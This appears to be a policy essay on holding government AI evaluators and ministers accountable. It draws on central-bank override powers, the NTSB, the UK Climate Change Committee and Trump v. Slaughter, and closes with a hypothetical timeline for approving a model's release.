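In the late 1950s the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, kept money tight while unemployment was high. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, told Parliament that monetary policy was the Bank's responsibility, which was convenient while the policy was unpopular. But the government wanted to stimulate the economy and had no clear power to make Coyne help. On 30 May 1961 it asked him to resign, and he refused. *To the next level*, a study of Canadian monetary policy, recounts that the House of Commons voted to declare his post vacant, the bill failed in the Senate, and Coyne then resigned.

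His successor made sure no minister could disown the Bank's policy again. Rasminsky (1961), in *Statement by Louis Rasminsky, Governor of the Bank of Canada*, wrote that the Bank is responsible for monetary policy in the ordinary course of events, but that a government that disapproves of the policy has the right and duty to direct the Bank to change it. Parliament put this into law in 1967, and the power to direct the Bank is now in section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). Australia and the United Kingdom have similar powers.

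| Country | When ministers can override the bank | What they must disclose | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | After consulting the governor, if they still disagree | A written directive, in specific terms and for a fixed period, which they publish at once and lay before Parliament | None |
| Australia | If the government and the bank's board cannot agree | The order, with statements from both the government and the board | None |
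| United Kingdom | In extreme economic circumstances, if the public interest requires it | An order that lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case | None |

None of the three powers has been used in their combined history of about 150 years. This may be a success, because ministers who must publish and defend any override have a reason to attempt one only when they are willing to answer for the result. They also share responsibility for the decisions they leave alone, because they cannot say that they were powerless. In 2024, for example, the Australian Greens demanded that the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, use his power to cut interest rates, and he had to defend his refusal.

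Canada had a similar test in 2023. Perspectives Journal's *Bank of Canada Independence Vs. Accountability* describes how the premiers of three provinces, each from a different party, wrote to the Bank asking it not to raise rates further. The governor, Tiff Macklem, objected that they were putting its independence at risk. The federal finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, went no further than calling a decision to hold rates "a welcome relief". Unlike the premiers, she could issue the Bank a directive, so if she had complained, anyone could have asked why she hadn't issued one.

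However, ministers would also leave the power unused if they could get what they wanted in private, or if they wanted the bank as a scapegoat. We can't rule out either explanation from the record. We can learn more from cases where someone has used a power. After Kathleen Sebelius openly overruled the FDA on emergency contraception, a federal judge struck down her decision in 2013 as politically motivated.

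A minister keen on AI investment might override every inconvenient rating and be proud of it. Publication would not prevent this, but the minister would find it harder to blame the institute afterwards. Automatic expiry, as in the British law, would also force the minister to defend the choice again.

### Advice and the minister's reply

Findings are harder to hide or ignore when they must be published and the government must reply to them. Both duties apply to the work of the UK's Climate Change Committee, an expert body set up under the Climate Change Act 2008. The committee recommends a legal limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. Ministers then propose a limit to Parliament, and if theirs differs from the committee's, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports on progress every summer, and the government must reply by 15 October.

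UK governments set the first six carbon budgets at the level the Climate Change Committee recommended. That is encouraging, but a minister risks little by accepting a limit that will bind someone else a decade later. Ministers have been slower to adopt the policies needed to meet the budgets, and a government can satisfy its duty to reply to the committee with a few pages of generalities. An AI law could be stricter by requiring ministers to accept or reject each recommendation and give a reason for each rejection. A future parliament could still repeal that duty. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the whole Climate Change Act.

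Immediate publication is a bad idea when a finding would help attackers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, tells the maker about a flaw privately and publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Makers have fixed more than nine in ten of the flaws within that period. An AI institute could publish a short verdict at once and the technical report later, with dangerous details removed.

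The deadline should apply to whoever removes material from a report. In October 2019, the British parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference for final clearance. He cleared it the day after that December's general election, and the public first read it in July 2020. If the law had let the committee publish after a fixed period, Johnson would have had to object openly to keep the report from voters. Some findings, such as a new way to break encryption, may have to stay secret longer than 90 days. An independent reviewer could then renew the delay and announce the renewal without revealing the subject.

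### A separate investigator

A regulator that investigates its own decision after a disaster has an incentive to blame someone else. For this reason, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't make rules or fine anyone. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to the department. Courts can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate.

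The US National Transportation Safety Board has been willing to embarrass the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Six weeks later the board reported that it had found, in data available to the FAA, 85 earlier cases in which a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close there. By the board's own figures, recipients have acted on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, though it may avoid making ones it expects them to refuse.

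For AI, the same logic would separate testing, regulating and investigating. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain's AI institute to be legally independent but have no regulatory powers. Its model is the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance on health data and leaves enforcement to another body. It cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because the government meant to make the centre independent and never did. A separate regulator could then hold the legal powers that the Commons committee found missing.

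Three bodies would compete for the few people who understand advanced models. To reduce this competition, the investigator could be small and borrow specialists after an incident, as long as those specialists had not tested or approved the model. Having more bodies also makes it easier to obscure who is to blame, so the law would have to give each one a separate task.

### Counting delays as well as releases

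In the medicines example, the approval threshold fell to about 9 per cent because the agency received only a tenth of the blame for delay. If published estimates raised that share to a half, the threshold would rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 33 per cent. Such estimates would also help in the opposite case, where officials fear blame for delay more than blame for release.

Researchers can estimate both the benefits and the harms of faster regulatory decisions, as they have for American drug reviews. The FDA began reviewing drugs faster after a 1992 deal with drug companies. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. Even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons, patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life.

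In AI, an outside panel could list every model that officials held back in a year, estimate what customers lost and check whether similar models released elsewhere did any harm. Developers would exaggerate their losses, so the panel would need their sales data and should publish its estimate as a range. A harder problem is that a delay that prevented an attack may look like a mistake, because no attack happened. The panel should judge officials on the evidence they had at the time as well as on the outcome.

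### Tenure, budgets and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Removal protection and multi-year budgets make it harder for politicians to punish a body for an unwelcome finding, or to replace its head to look as if they are acting. In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled out removal protection for most regulators.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without alleging any of the grounds the law required. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling a precedent from 1935. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to dismiss its members.

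He argued that when officials use power badly under a single president, people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that a body independent of the president often becomes more dependent on Congress, which fits the Fed's history fairly well.

A president who can dismiss the head of an agency has less excuse for what the agency does. But this argument about blame assumes that voters know who controls what, and the research that Stephanopoulos reviewed suggests that most don't. The power to dismiss people also makes scapegoating easier, because a president can fire an agency's head after a failure and present that as the remedy. An evaluator whose head fears dismissal may also leave out the findings that voters need to blame the right person.

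The ruling leaves some room for removal protection. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it noted that an earlier case had treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" differently. An AI evaluator that only tests and reports might seem to qualify as investigative. On the same day, in the Cook case, the Court upheld removal protection for Fed governors.

The experience of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suggests that technical expertise may not protect a board's members from dismissal. President Trump dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group representing Brown, argued in court that the board was an expert body without substantial executive power. The Senate confirmed a replacement by 50 votes to 45 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired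 NTSB Democrat*, 2026). On 31 October 2026 a federal judge dismissed Brown's case, holding that the board's members do use executive power (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Brown v. Trump*). By then the White House had dismissed another member, Todd Inman. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026) reports that Inman's dismissal left the board short-staffed with more than 1,000 investigations under way.

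Other judges are still working out how far the Slaughter ruling goes. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) covers an appeal about two government boards. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that a dismissed immigration judge can continue to sue.

Congress can still protect a body in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum requirements, supermajority voting and Senate confirmation of members. An AI law might require four of a board's five members to agree before the board could withhold a finding. But under such rules, a president may be able to stop a body from acting at all by leaving seats empty.

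Congress could also put the experts in its own branch. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice from the 1970s until 1995. A president could not easily dismiss the revived office's staff, but Congress could close it by cutting off its funding, as it did with the original. The article accepts that spreading expertise and authority beyond the executive could also slow down a later administration with good policies.

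Britain has more freedom to protect an evaluator. Its Office for Budget Responsibility publishes economic forecasts with each budget but can't block a budget. The chancellor can't dismiss the office's leaders without the consent of a committee of MPs, and the Treasury sets out its funding several years ahead. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office, and investors sold British government bonds heavily. The missing forecast was only one reason for the sell-off, but a 2024 law now requires the office to publish its own assessment if a government does this again. An AI institute could have a similar right to report on models that ministers had not asked it to examine.

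### Outside assessors for the NSA

Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA help write the tests for advanced models and then decide which models reach the threshold. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests from outside. These centres are private or university-run, but they work mainly for the government under contracts that restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would also have NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

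An extra assessor takes time and money, although the Federation replies that the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. A more serious weakness is that the centres depend on the Pentagon for their income, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could lose work by contradicting the NSA, though they would have little to fear from a developer. The plan would probably catch technical mistakes, but it would do less to show voters who was responsible for them unless someone outside the executive, such as a congressional committee, also received the assessments.

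### Tucker's conditions for delegating

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should give a decision to an independent body, whose members voters can't remove, only if they can set it a clear goal, the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled, and politicians could not credibly commit to the goal themselves. The body should not make big choices about who gains and who loses. It should explain how it will use its discretion, and legislators must be able to tell whether it is succeeding. The law should establish in advance who decides in an emergency. Expertise alone doesn't justify delegation, because experts can advise without deciding.

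By these standards, a central bank with an inflation target qualifies, but an independent body with the final say over AI releases does not, at least for now, because there is no agreed goal or measure of success. The public also has not decided how much danger it would accept in exchange for faster growth or better medicine.

Critics might object that making a body independent always reduces voters' control, however carefully legislators design it. Tucker answers that elected legislators choose the body's goal and can take back its power. This answer works well when the body's mistakes are reversible. It is less convincing if an independent regulator could approve the release of an open-weight model, because legislators could not recall the model even if they abolished the regulator.

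The objection is much weaker against an evaluator, because protecting its right to publish takes no decision away from voters and helps them judge the people who do decide. The best arrangement for AI may therefore be for independent evaluators to publish findings and politicians to make the decisions.

### One decision from start to finish

In one hypothetical design, a parliament has passed a law and voted on a limit. No more than 5 in 100 volunteers without hacking skills may complete a simulated attack on a hospital network with a model's help. The institute tests a new model before release, and 12 of 100 volunteers succeed. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 6 and 20 per cent, so the institute rates the model as dangerous.

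| Day | Who acts | What they do | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Submits the model | Nothing |
| 30 | Institute | Rates it against the limit | The rating, its confidence and what it did not test |
| 33 | Regulator | Forbids release | The order and its legal basis |
| 47 | Minister | Upholds or overrides the order | A signed decision, with reasons |
| 137 | Institute | Releases its technical report | The report, without details that would help attackers |

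If the minister does nothing by day 47, the model stays off the market and the minister has to explain the delay to a committee of MPs. An override expires after 90 days unless parliament approves it. For an open-weight model, expiry would be useless after the model's release, so parliament would have to approve the override before then.

Suppose the minister overrides the order because a foreign rival already sells something similar, and a gang then uses the model against a dozen hospitals. The minister is accountable for the release and can no longer deflect blame by saying that government experts examined the model, because anyone can read that they rated it as dangerous. The developer is still accountable for the product and can be sued.

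If only 3 volunteers had succeeded and the attack happened anyway, the separate investigator would check the test. The institute would answer for a careless test, but if it had tested properly, the fault might lie in the limit parliament chose. If the minister upheld the order and the model later seemed harmless, the case would go into the annual report on delays.

This is slower than many developers would like, and some might launch elsewhere first. The American order already allows up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get a model, so the extra wait is about two and a half weeks. A model already on sale would need a faster route, such as an immediate suspension that the minister signs and that lapses after 14 days.

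A minister could also press the institute in private to change its rating before day 30. To discourage this, the institute could log every contact with ministers and their staff about the model and publish the log with the rating. But the log would include only the contacts that people disclose, and a director who hopes for another term may know what the minister wants without being told. Appointing directors for one long, non-renewable term would reduce their incentive to please the minister.
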